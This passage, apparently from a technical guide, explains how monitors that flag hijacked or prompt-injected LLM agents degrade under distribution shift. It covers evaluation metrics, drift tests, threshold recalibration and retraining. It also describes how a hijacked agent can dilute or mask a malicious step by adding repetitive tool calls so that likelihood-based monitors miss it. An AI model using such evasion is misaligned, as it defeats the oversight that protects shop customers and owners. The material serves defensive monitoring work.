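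Dividing by the number of steps gives −2 for both sessions, but a single bad step may barely change the average in a long session. Suppose one step of the warranty claim, an email to an unknown address, has a log-likelihood of −20, or about one chance in 500 million. The average is then (59 × −2 − 20) / 60 = −2.3, still close to −2. In a ten-step session, the same email would lower the average to −3.8.

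Comparing each session with harmless sessions of the same length removes the penalty on long sessions, but a single bad step is still hard to detect in a long one. If the scores of ordinary steps are independent, with a mean of −2 nats and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard deviation of the total is about 4.7 nats over ten steps and 11.6 over 60. The email lowers either total by 18 nats. If totals are normally distributed and the threshold flags 1% of harmless sessions of each length, the detector would catch the email about 94% of the time in the short session and 22% in the long one. Scoring each session by its least likely step avoids this dilution but gives long sessions more chances of a false alarm, as with AlignmentCheck.

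A hijack can make a session look more familiar by adding repetitive steps, because after a few order lookups in a row, another is easy to predict. In an invented example, a hijacked agent reads a ticket (log-likelihood −2 nats), looks up twenty orders (−0.5 each on average) and sends the stolen addresses (−8). The total is −20, the same as for an ordinary ten-step refund, and the average per step is −0.9, higher than the refund's −2. Neither score would raise an alarm. A similar mechanism gave images of house numbers, which are also repetitive, a high likelihood.

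### What counts as unfamiliar for an agent

A dog is out of distribution for an image classifier trained only on cats and trucks, but agents have no comparable list of classes. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) noted in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that there was no common understanding of the term for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error. Several actions can be equally good in the same situation, so an unusual action isn't necessarily a mistake.

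They propose defining unfamiliarity by changes in how the environment responds to actions. A minor change shouldn't affect the agent's performance or trigger an alarm. A severe change should trigger one because the agent's behaviour may fail. They focus on these two extremes and leave the boundary between them open. At the shop, an extra column in the order database would probably be minor. A change to the refund tool so that it took amounts in pence instead of pounds would be severe, although the tool's name and the agent's calls would look the same.

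The detector by Haider and colleagues scores one step at a time. Five neural networks predict the environment's next state from its current state and the agent's action, and a large prediction error counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. This avoids adding up scores over a whole session, though Haider and colleagues note that how the prediction errors are combined affects the detector's sensitivity.

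The detector was tested on simulated robots, where the next state is a short list of numbers. An equivalent detector at the shop would predict what each tool returns. It might detect a change in the format of lookup_order's output. But customers' messages vary so much that the output of read_ticket would be hard to predict even when nobody had planted anything in it.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, tested OOD detection on language-model agents that operate phones, computers and web browsers through the screen. At each step, the detector receives the user's instruction and a screenshot, so it judges the agent's inputs rather than a record of tool calls.

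One study fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that processes text and images, on AITZ, a dataset covering more than 70 scenarios in Android apps. It treated AITZ's own test set as familiar and everything in eight other datasets as unfamiliar. The best existing method measured distances between the model's internal representations, using whichever of the model's layers worked best.

| Platform | AUROC of the best existing method | Unfamiliar inputs missed when accepting 95% of familiar ones |
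|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | 0.761 | 48.9% |
| Computer | 0.897 | 45.6% |
| Web browser | 0.898 | 31.8% |

Scores based on the model's uncertainty about its output did worse, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.67.

GEM, the new method, first turns every training input into a vector and finds their centre. It then records each vector's distance from the centre and fits a mixture of bell curves to those distances. A new input counts as familiar if its distance is within a set number of standard deviations of any curve's mean. GEM was 100% accurate on five of the eight datasets and 99.4%, 96.9% and 89.5% accurate on the other three.

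The results were much less stable when Wu and colleagues changed the model that produces the vectors. On the smartphone datasets, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% with five models but fell to 33% with two versions of OS-Atlas, 29% with LLaVA-1.5 and 30% with a combination of BLIP and BERT. The F1 scores imply that GEM missed about 94% of unfamiliar smartphone inputs with OS-Atlas and nearly all of them with LLaVA-1.5, assuming that familiar inputs are the positive class, as they are in the paper's false-positive rates. LLaVA-1.5 failed in the same way on the computer datasets, but its accuracy there was 72% because most of the test inputs were familiar.

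The paper offers two explanations, that OS-Atlas had already been trained on most of the smartphone datasets and that LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP capture less visual detail. If the first is correct, this is a serious limitation in practice, because owners often don't know what data their agent's model was trained on.

Wu and colleagues want GEM to identify instructions that exceed an agent's abilities or ask for functions that don't exist, but their labels record only which dataset an input came from. Datasets can differ in screen size, image quality and the wording of instructions, none of which determines whether the agent can do the task. An Android task from another dataset may be no harder than one from AITZ, yet flagging it counts as correct. GEM's near-perfect accuracy may therefore mean that it detects the source of the data. This is an inference from how the test inputs were labelled, and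 the paper does not draw it. It would fit with Fomin's finding that a classifier could nearly always identify which dataset a prompt came from.

The paper also reports that, within AITZ, the agent tended to succeed more often on inputs farther from the centre. This casts further doubt on the link between distance and ability, since we would expect the agent to succeed less often on those inputs if distance measured how far a task was beyond its abilities.

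Some evidence suggests that GEM's warnings are useful. In a test that mixed AITZ with one other dataset, Wu and colleagues sent GPT-4o, a larger model, every input that GEM flagged. The share of correct steps rose from 49.4% with the fine-tuned agent alone to 58.8%. Part of this gain may come simply from using GPT-4o, however the inputs were chosen. Sending GPT-4o the same number of randomly chosen inputs would show how much GEM's selection contributed.

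A stricter test of the detector would hold out some apps within AITZ while keeping the screenshots and instructions in the same style. It would also record whether the agent fails on the held-out apps, so that a warning about an app the agent handles well would count as a false alarm.

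## Measuring how far a detector has degraded

To measure how far its detector has degraded, the shop needs the detector's recall and false-positive rate on the new sessions. It can't work out how many attacks the detector now misses just from seeing that those sessions look unfamiliar. Before a change goes live, developers can estimate both rates on labelled test sessions. Afterwards, the shop has thousands of new sessions but hardly any labels for estimating them.

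### Holding out one factor at a time

Developers can simulate a change by keeping some sessions out of training and testing the detector on them. The table shows how the shop could do this for each kind of change.

| Change | Train on | Test on | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Refund sessions | Warranty sessions | Tools, model, rules and methods of attack |
| Tool | Sessions that use issue_refund | The same tasks with create_credit | Tasks, model and rules |
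| Model | Sessions from the old model | The same tasks run on the new model | Tools, rules and, if possible, hardware |
| Rule | Traces labelled under the £100 limit | The same traces relabelled under the £500 limit | The traces themselves |
| Time | Sessions up to June | Sessions from July onwards | Nothing |

A split by date is the most realistic because it includes every change that happened in July, but it can't show which of those changes degraded the detector. The other splits can, as long as only one factor changes.

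Each test also needs a baseline on the same kind of session, because some kinds are harder to classify than others. In the domain tests by Abbasi and colleagues, the combined regression had a higher AUROC on web browsing when that domain was held out of training (0.862) than on medical records when they were included (0.786), even though holding out web browsing had lowered the AUROC on that domain by 0.065.

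Developers should set the threshold before they see the test sessions and keep it fixed. Recall can miss its target even without a shift. With a threshold meant to give 80% recall, the sequence model caught only 68.2% of hijacked sessions in the standard AgentDrift test set, so any later loss should be measured from 68.2%.

AUROC, FPR and recall for each group of sessions then show whether the detector's ranking or its threshold has failed, and in which groups. Results for small groups are uncertain, especially if many sessions share a task and so resemble each other. For AgentDojo, Abbasi and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling 117 groups of runs, where the runs in each group had the same user task. Resampling the 2,686 traces individually would have treated repeated runs of one task as independent evidence.

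*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, recommends testing every update on two sets. One is a regression set that stays the same from version to version, and the other contains fresh examples of distribution shift. It also proposes a simple measure of change between versions t and t+1:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t gives for request x. For the shop, the outcome is "flagged" or "not flagged". Suppose the shop reruns 500 stored tickets after an update, and the detector newly flags 10 harmless sessions and newly misses 10 hijacked ones. The number of alerts stays the same, but D is 4%. As *RADE* points out, a changed outcome may be an improvement, so D identifies cases to inspect and isn't an error rate.

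Some outcomes change without any update. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 identical AlignmentCheck calls on each of two language models, 3% of the verdicts on single steps differed. The shop should therefore run the old version twice to measure how much disagreement is normal.

### Attack shares in published evaluations

Most published evaluations don't provide the figures an owner needs. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that also contained normal examples, and no evaluation varied that share. Six evaluations neither tested detectors on a second benchmark or data source nor compared them with detectors trained on the target data. The other five did only part of this. Advani, for example, tested Trajectory Guard on outside datasets that contained only anomalies, so the tests could measure recall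 but not false alarms.

Only four of the eleven studies reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, and only Dang tested attackers who adapt to the detector. Abbasi and colleagues found the studies through targeted searches and say they may have missed some, so these counts describe only the eleven studies they found.

Because precision depends on prevalence, one detector can look very different at these shares. The combined regression's recall of 77.1% and FPR of 19.2% on AgentDrift give these results:

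| Share of harmful sessions | Precision |
|---|---|
| 86.3% (highest in the audit) | 96% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 16.5% (lowest in the audit) | 44% |
| 2% | 7.6% |

A paper that reported only the first figure would make the detector look excellent, but more than nine in ten of its alerts would be false for an owner who faces few attacks.

### Precision at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues calculated precision at low attack rates from recall and the false positive rate, using all the test sessions. In an earlier version of the study, they had discarded hijacked sessions to reach the desired attack rate. That left so few hijacked sessions that the confidence interval for one measure of the combined regression was about two and a half times as wide.

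The table shows the results on AgentDrift if 2% of sessions are hijacked. For AlignmentCheck, one flagged step counts as an alert.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only regression | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Combined regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
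| Word-based detector | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

With an AUROC of 0.879, the combined regression raises about 12 false alarms for every real one. The word-based detector had perfect precision because it flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but its true FPR could be as high as 0.4%, which would lower its precision to 77%. It also benefits from the stock phrases in AgentDrift.

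Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. The combined regression's precision is 11.7% if all harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table comes from a mixture with 27% hard negatives, a proportion the benchmark's makers chose. An owner whose agent often does legitimate work that looks suspicious should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

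On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck's precision at a 2% attack rate was 9.6% with Llama and 32.0% with Claude. The Claude figure has a wide 95% confidence interval (20.3% to 59.1%) because AgentDojo contains few harmless sessions. With Claude, AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. A monitor's FPR can therefore differ greatly between two benchmarks even without training on either, so the shop can't assume that a published figure applies to its own sessions.

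One measure combines all thresholds but still takes rarity into account. Prevalence-weighted average precision is

Σ_k (R_k − R_{k−1}) × precision_k(π)

where R_k is recall at the kth threshold, from strictest to loosest, and precision_k(π) is precision at that threshold if a share π of sessions is harmful. The combined regression scores 0.523 at a prevalence of 10%, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%, while its AUROC is 0.879 throughout.

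### Comparing old and new sessions without labels

After deployment, the shop can check whether recent sessions differ from those the detector was trained on. A two-sample test estimates how likely a difference at least this large would be if both samples came from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares a single number, such as the detector's score or the number of calls. For each value z, it takes the share of old sessions at or below z and the share of new ones, and finds the largest gap between them:

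Z = max_z |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose harmless scores follow N(0,1) and then all rise by 1. The largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is about 0.38. With 100 sessions from each period, a gap of 0.19 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would almost certainly detect the change. If only 30% of sessions shift, the largest gap shrinks to 0.11, which is significant only with about 280 or more sessions from each period.

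A shift in rare harmful sessions is much harder to detect. If 1% of sessions are harmful and only their scores fall by 1, recall halves, but the largest gap between the two periods' cumulative score distributions is 0.004. A gap that small would need about 250,000 sessions from each period to reach significance. Comparing alert rates would need about 8,000, because the alert rate counts only high scores, where the change occurs.

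To test several features, developers can run a KS test on each. More tests give more chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With Sanna's 51 features and an overall level of 5%, a change in a single feature would need a p-value below about 0.1% to count as significant.

Separate tests can miss changes in how features go together. For example, the shop may see as many long sessions and as many long documents as before, but the long documents may now occur in the short sessions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. It uses a similarity function k(x, x′) that is 1 for identical sessions and approaches 0 for very different ones:

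MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the average similarity is 0.6 between two old sessions, 0.6 between two new ones, and 0.4 between an old one and a new one, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − (2 × 0.4) = 0.4. If both groups come from the same distribution, the result should be close to 0. To judge whether a result is significant, developers shuffle the "old" and "new" labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels give a value at least as large.

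Another method trains a classifier to tell old sessions from new ones. Developers train it on half of each group and test it on the rest. With 200 test sessions, 100 old and 100 new, it must classify at least 115 correctly to differ significantly from guessing. If 30% of the new sessions are warranty claims and nothing else has changed, even the best possible classifier would be right only 65% of the time, because the other new sessions look just like old ones. The method's advantage is that it also identifies the sessions most typical of the new period, which a person can then read.

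*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these methods on image classifiers under many artificial shifts. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected, using the best image representation for the KS tests and for MMD.

| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the image classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
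| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier of old and new images | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The KS tests worked best on the outputs of the classifier already in service. This is convenient for the shop, which stores its detector's scores anyway. But when only 10% of the images had changed, the tests detected 25% of shifts with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may work better in such cases.

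Outputs can also stay the same while the behaviour behind them changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons than before. It recommends monitoring the distribution of the agent's written reasoning as well, and treats a large, lasting change in that distribution as a reason for review. Such a change doesn't prove a fault, because the written reasoning may not match what drives the agent.

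A significant difference may also be harmless. In one experiment by Rabanser and colleagues, the new images showed objects from different angles. Statistical tests detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests even found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes slanted slightly differently. With enough sessions, the shop would find a significant difference every month, so it needs to know how much each difference matters.

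### IBM's monitor for software logs

Two-sample tests compare fixed sets of sessions, but a detector's owner wants to check continuously. *Data Drift Monitoring for Log Anomaly Detection Pipelines* (Wani, Ackerman and colleagues, 2023) describes an IBM method for software logs. The method sorts log lines into templates, such as "error obtaining quote", and counts each template in every ten-second window. The frequencies from a normal period form the baseline.

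The method then calculates a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the recent counts fit updated template frequencies than baseline frequencies. A factor near 1 favours neither. The monitor raises an alarm when the factor exceeds 1/α, which is 20 when α is 0.05, or about 3 on the method's logarithmic scale.

To test the monitor, Wani and colleagues took logs from five services and simulated 500 normal windows followed by 500 in which 30% of the content came from logs recorded two years later. They ran 50 simulations per service, with the monitor using either the last 100 windows or the full history.

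| Service | False alarm before the change, last 100 windows | Delay | False alarm before the change, full history | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0% | 13 min | 0% | 31 min |
| MMR | 20% | 4 min | 0% | 7 min |
| NLU | 86% | 6 min | 30% | 11 min |
| STR | 84% | 9 min | 22% | 22 min |
| STRS | 8% | 13 min | 0% | 33 min |

The percentages are shares of simulations, not of log lines. The monitor always raised an alarm, but for two services it usually raised it before anything had changed. Using the full history reduced false alarms but slowed detection. The changes were easy to detect because at most 1% of the later logs matched baseline templates.

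With an α of 0.05, one might expect a false alarm in about 5% of simulations, far fewer than 86%. Wani and colleagues say the limit may need correcting because the moving window forgets old data. The extra false alarms could also come from assuming that log lines are independent and have constant probabilities.

Tool calls would violate that assumption too. If the shop counted calls to each tool, the monitor would treat twenty order lookups from one hijacked session as twenty separate pieces of evidence, even though they are closely related. Counting the sessions that use each tool would reduce the problem.

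A person has to interpret the method's results. Wani and colleagues call a temporary deviation an anomaly and a lasting one drift, and they want owners to retrain only after drift, though they admit the distinction can be subjective. At the shop, a long attack could look like drift, and retraining on those sessions would make the detector treat the attack as normal.

### Why the alert rate is ambiguous

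The simplest thing to monitor is the share of sessions that the detector flags. With prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F, it is

alert rate = πR + (1 − π)F

The alert rate depends on three unknowns (recall, FPR and prevalence), so a change in the alert rate alone doesn't show which of them changed. With a recall of 75%, an FPR of 1% and a prevalence of 1%, the alert rate is 1.7%. A rise to 4.2% could mean that 30% of harmless sessions now belong to a new task type with an FPR of 9.2%, or that attacks now make up 4.3% of sessions. The table shows both cases for 10,000 sessions.

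| | Before | New task type | More attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 100 | 100 | 429 |
| Real alerts | 75 | 75 | 322 |
| False alerts | 99 | 343 | 96 |
| All alerts | 174 | 418 | 418 |
| Precision | 43% | 18% | 77% |

If the extra alerts come from a new task type, the detector has degraded, but if they come from more attacks on the shop, it is working exactly as before. Reviewers can't tell which from the alert rate, but they can by checking a small random sample of alerts. Of 50 alerts, about 9 would be real in the first case and about 39 in the second.

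A steady alert rate doesn't mean the detector is still working well either. If recall fell from 75% to 37% while the FPR rose from 1% to 1.4%, the alert rate would still be 1.7%. Reviewing alerts would reveal the drop in precision, from 43% to 21%, but not how many attacks the detector had missed.

### Estimating prevalence and accuracy without labels

An owner can solve the equation by assuming that recall and FPR haven't changed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, develop this method for any number of classes. In their example, a program that normally diagnoses pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients suddenly does so in 5% of them, and a clinic wants to know the true rate. With two classes, the estimate is

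π = (alert rate − F) / (R − F)

The method assumes prevalence shift, meaning that the share of harmful sessions may change but harmful and harmless sessions each look as they did before. Both classes must occur in the training data, and R must differ from F. If R and F are almost equal, small errors change the estimate greatly. The transferred combined regression had rates of 22.5% and 22.4% on AgentDojo, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the alert rate would move the estimated prevalence from 0% to 100%.

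For the shop's alert rate of 4.2%, the formula gives a prevalence of 4.3%, even if the new task type is the real cause of that alert rate. The shop would then believe that 77% of its alerts were real when the true figure was 18%. The method can't measure degradation in this case because it assumes the detector hasn't degraded.

However, Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to check the assumption. The shop can reweight its old labelled sessions so that 4.3% of them are harmful, then compare them with the new sessions using a kernel test such as MMD. If the only change is that attacks became more common, the two groups should match. If the new sessions include warranty claims, the groups would still differ, because the old sessions contain none.

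Other methods estimate accuracy directly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proposes average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of the old labelled sessions. Developers choose a threshold that its confidence exceeds on 90% of those sessions. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 80% of the new sessions, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

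This method works only if the relationship between confidence and correctness stays the same. It fails when the detector is confidently wrong. For example, harmless sessions may score far above the threshold because every tool is unknown, and the method would count each of these mistakes as correct. Its errors were also larger when the new data contained subpopulations missing from training, as happens at the shop when warranty claims arrive. The paper proves that no method can work for every shift, because the same unlabelled data can fit different error rates.

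Accuracy is also a poor quantity to estimate when attacks are rare. At 1% prevalence, halving the recall of the shop's detector lowers its accuracy only from 98.8% to 98.4%. An estimate of accuracy would have to be precise to a few tenths of a percentage point to show the loss.

### Measuring false alarms with labels

Labels remove most of this ambiguity, but people have to provide them. For a random sample of n harmless sessions, the 95% margin of error for the FPR is roughly 1.96 × √(F(1 − F)/n). Estimating an FPR of 1% to within half a percentage point therefore takes

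n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,500 sessions

Detecting a large deterioration takes far fewer sessions. In 200 harmless sessions, the shop would expect 2 false alarms at an FPR of 1% and 18 at an FPR of 9.2%. If it suspects that the problem is in warranty claims, it should sample 200 warranty-claim sessions, because a sample of all sessions would contain too few of them.

Rabanser and colleagues automate this choice. They use the classifier that separates old data from new, label the examples it most confidently assigns to the new data, and check the original model's accuracy on them. In their image tests, the number of labels needed was between 0.1% and 1% of the number of samples. This method measures performance on the sessions that look newest, not on the average session. At the shop, it could give an FPR near 9.2% for warranty claims when the rate for all harmless sessions was 3.5%.

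### Measuring missed attacks with labels

Recall is harder to measure because random samples contain few attacks. If 2% of sessions are attacks, a random sample of 200 sessions contains about four. If the detector caught three of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from 19% to 99%. Estimating a recall of 75% to within ten points takes about 72 attacks, or 3,600 random sessions.

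The shop can save work by reviewing all alerts and only a sample of the other sessions. In the earlier example, 10,000 sessions produce 174 alerts, of which 75 are real. The remaining 9,826 sessions contain 25 missed attacks. A random sample of 500 would include one or two of them on average, but none about 28% of the time. Each missed attack in the sample represents about 20 in total, so the estimated recall is 100% if the sample contains none, 79% if it contains one and 66% if it contains two.

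Targeted sampling finds more missed attacks. If scores follow the two normal distributions used earlier, the 500 unflagged sessions with the highest scores contain about 18 of the 25 missed attacks. But these sessions aren't representative, so treating them as a random sample would suggest about 350 missed attacks and a recall of 18%. Assuming that they include every missed attack would give a recall of 81%, compared with the true figure of 75%.

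The bias is worst when the detector's ranking has failed, because missed attacks may then have low scores and never reach a reviewer. To avoid it, the shop can give every session some chance of selection, with a higher chance for suspicious ones. It then counts each attack it finds as one divided by that session's chance of selection, so an attack with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50. The estimate is correct on average, although a single low-scoring attack can change it a lot. Selecting sessions with a different monitor also helps, since it may give high scores to attacks the detector missed.

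Reviewers' mistakes can also make a detector seem to have degraded when it has not. Suppose reviewers recognise every attack but wrongly label 0.5% of harmless sessions as attacks. In 10,000 sessions containing 100 real attacks, they would add about 50 false ones. If the detector rarely flags those 50, its measured recall falls from 75% to about 50%. A second review of every supposed attack that the detector missed would prevent most of this error.

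When real attacks are scarce, the shop can test the detector with attacks of its own. It plants malicious instructions in tickets on a copy of its system, lets the agent run and counts how many of the successful hijacks the detector flags. It has to repeat the test after each change. If one attempt in ten succeeds, it needs about 720 attempts to get 72 hijacks.

The result applies only to the attacks the shop has tried. Suppose the detector catches 90% of crude attacks and 30% of subtle ones. If 80% of the seeded attacks are crude, measured recall is 78%. If 80% of real attacks are subtle, actual recall is 42%. Reporting recall separately for each type of attack exposes this problem, but it can't reveal types nobody thought of.

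Reusing the same text inflates recall further, because a detector can learn to recognise the wording, as with AgentDojo's fixed attack strings. Abbasi and colleagues recommend varying the text and altering anything an attacker controls. When they lengthened the instructions, the step-embedding detector's recall fell from 79.6% to 53.1%. A seeded test that used only short instructions would have missed this weakness.

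## Updating a detector as behaviour changes

A detector can degrade even if its owner changes nothing, because customers, attackers and outside software keep changing. In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) measured this using ten years of network connection records from Kyoto University, most of them from honeypots, which are machines that exist to attract attackers. They trained detectors on traffic from 2006 to 2010, then tested them on other traffic from those years, traffic from 2011 to 2013, and traffic from 2014 and 2015.

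The table gives the AUROC of six detectors. XGBoost learned from labelled attacks and normal connections, while the others trained only on normal ones.

| Detector | What makes a connection suspicious | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSVDD | It lies far from the centre of normal traffic in a neural network's features | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| Local outlier factor | It has few close neighbours | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
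| Isolation forest | A few random splits separate it from the rest | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| BERT | Its features are hard to predict from one another | 0.845 | 0.861 | 0.282 |
| Autoencoder | The network reconstructs it poorly | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |
| XGBoost | It resembles labelled attacks | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.387 |

In the last period, all six detectors ranked attacks below normal connections more often than above them. The decline had accelerated. DeepSVDD lost 6 points by 2011–2013 and another 52 after that. Dragoi and colleagues trace the sharp drop partly to DNS traffic (lookups of internet addresses), whose share rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Attacks from the last two years also resembled normal traffic from the training years. The slow decline until 2013 would have given a detector's owner no warning of the drop that followed.

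Some of the earlier losses came from how the researchers prepared the data. When they did not group three numerical features into ranges, the autoencoder's AUROC in 2011–2013 was 0.868 instead of 0.441, but it still fell to 0.308 in 2014–2015.

Dragoi and colleagues also tried three ways of training BERT on the data from 2006 to 2010. Training on all five years at once and continuing the training year by year both gave an average AUROC of 0.627 over the five test years. Distillation, in which each year's new model also learns to imitate the previous one, raised the average to 0.661, but the distilled model still scored only 0.231 in 2014. None of these models was trained on data from the test years, so the experiment doesn't measure how much regular updates after 2010 would have helped. A model trained only on 2006 and 2007 averaged 0.713, so more data didn't guarantee a longer-lasting detector.

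These figures don't transfer directly to agents. Attacks made up 89.5% of the Kyoto traffic, and the normal traffic came from a server with only a few functions. Dragoi and colleagues found no clear shift in the software logs they examined, so some systems may also drift much less. None of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited lists a test over time, so they provide no comparable evidence for agents.

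Developers can prepare for some changes, for example by using dropout on tool inputs or a monitor that reads the current policy. Other changes require an update, and the kind that takes the least work does not change the detector itself.

### Moving the threshold

A new threshold helps only if harmful sessions still score higher than harmless ones. *SpecGuard* (2026), a detector of backdoors in language models, meets this condition on most kinds of prompt. It measures how often the model accepts proposed continuations of its text, because a triggered backdoor lowers this rate. The normal rate is lower and more varied for open-ended summaries than for structured tasks, so a threshold that suits one task can be badly wrong for another. The detector could still work with a separate threshold for each task, since its AUROC was 0.979 on conversations, 1.000 on mathematics, 0.965 on programming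 and 0.874 on summaries.

The shop could choose a new threshold without labels by flagging the same share of sessions as before. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from AgentDrift's held-out domains. The combined regression's FPR fell from between 50% and 72% to between 22% and 31%. At a 2% attack rate, however, the sequence model caught only 12% to 27% of hijacked sessions. It ranked sessions poorly in those domains, which probably explains why few hijacks were among the small share of sessions it could flag.

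The earlier example with normally distributed scores has the same problem. If only harmless scores rise by 1, the shop has to raise the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.22 to keep its alert rate at 1.7%. The FPR is then 1.3%, close to the original 1%, but recall drops from 75% to 41%.

Holding the alert rate constant can also make a detector miss more attacks when attacks become more common. Suppose the scores don't shift but attacks rise from 1% to 4.3% of sessions. To keep its alert rate at 1.7%, the shop would raise the threshold to about 3.27, and the detector would catch 169 of the 429 attacks in 10,000 sessions, instead of the 322 it would have caught at the old threshold.

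Calibrating on reviewed harmless sessions avoids this mistake, but the threshold for a low FPR depends on a few extreme scores. If the shop reviews 200 harmless sessions and sets the threshold at the second-highest score, it aims for an FPR of 1%, but the true rate could easily be between 0.1% and 2.8%. The sessions should also come from real use. *Beyond AUROC* warns that curated prompts can differ substantially from real users' messages, so a threshold set on one may have a very different FPR on the other.

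*SwarmReconGuard* (2026) ran into this difficulty when detecting groups of agents that look harmless individually but together gather information for an attack. In a test on held-out kinds of attack, one version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.841, but at the chosen threshold it caught only 39.3% of attacks, with an FPR of 4.46%. This test had far fewer observations for setting the threshold than the main experiment.

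### Rolling baselines

Some detectors compare each session with a baseline, such as the usual number of order lookups. The owner can regularly recalculate this baseline from recent sessions. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for the first baseline, including how often the agent chooses each tool, completes a task or passes one to a person. After that, it suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable agents.

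A rolling baseline works well for gradual, harmless change. Suppose the average number of lookups per session rises from 1.0 to 1.5 over ten weeks because more customers have several orders. A baseline from the previous week is never more than about 0.05 behind. A baseline fixed at the start would be 0.5 behind by the end, and the detector would flag many more honest sessions.

After a sudden change, the window has to fill with new sessions before the baseline is right again. If the shop uses a four-week window and switches to a new language model, only a quarter of the baseline comes from that model after one week. A shorter window adapts faster but contains fewer sessions, so chance affects the baseline more.

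A new baseline can repair a detector's ranking as well as its threshold, as it did when researchers recalibrated the monitor on a different language model. But it can't add signs of attack that the detector never learned to use.

### Retraining

If the signs of an attack have changed, the owner has to retrain the detector, which requires newly labelled sessions. A classifier needs both harmful and harmless sessions from the changed agent, even if it receives the language model's identity as an input. A detector that trains only on normal sessions needs no examples of attacks, but someone has to remove any attacks hidden among the new sessions, or the detector will learn to treat them as normal.

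The owner also has to decide what to do with the old sessions. Training a neural network only on new data can make it lose what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If the shop retrained its detector only on warranty claims, the detector might start flagging ordinary refunds as anomalous.

Keeping every old session in the training set can instead cause the detector to miss attacks. Suppose the old language model sometimes issued refunds without looking up the order, whereas the new one always looks it up. A detector trained on the old sessions still learns that skipping the lookup is normal, so it may miss a hijacked session in which the agent skips it.

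### Rejecting uncertain cases

The owner can withhold the detector's verdict on unfamiliar sessions and send them to a person instead of updating the detector straight away. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Transcendent, a method of this kind from malware detection. It compares each new example with known ones and calculates a p-value, roughly the share of known examples that are at least as unusual. A low p-value means the verdict may be unreliable.

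With a cut-off of 5%, the shop would send about 500 of every 10,000 harmless sessions to reviewers even if nothing had changed. As with OOD detection, a new type of task could add thousands more. Rejection therefore suits an owner who expects few unfamiliar sessions or can send them to a slower automated monitor.

Rejection doesn't repair the detector, although the reviewers' labels can later help retrain it. Like OOD detection, rejection also misses attacks that look ordinary.

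### OWAD's four steps

Han and colleagues developed OWAD to reduce the number of labels needed to update a detector. It works with neural detectors that train only on normal data and has four steps.

The system begins by calibrating the detector's scores. Raw scores often bunch together, and the difference between 0.92 and 0.99 may have no clear meaning. With high scores meaning suspicious, OWAD replaces a score s with

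C(s) = share of known normal examples that score below s

A calibrated score of 0.98 means that an example looks more suspicious than 98% of known normal examples. Calibration doesn't change how the detector ranks examples, but it spreads the scores of old normal data evenly between 0 and 1, which makes a change in new data easier to see.

OWAD then tests for a shift by sorting old and new calibrated scores into bins and comparing the two histograms. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if they match:

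D = Σ_b P(b) log(P(b) / Q(b))

Here P(b) is the share of new scores in bin b and Q(b) is the share of old ones. If the old scores divide equally between four bins and the new shares are 15%, 15%, 20% and 50%, the divergence is about 0.15. OWAD checks whether the difference could be due to chance by shuffling the "old" and "new" labels, as developers do with MMD.

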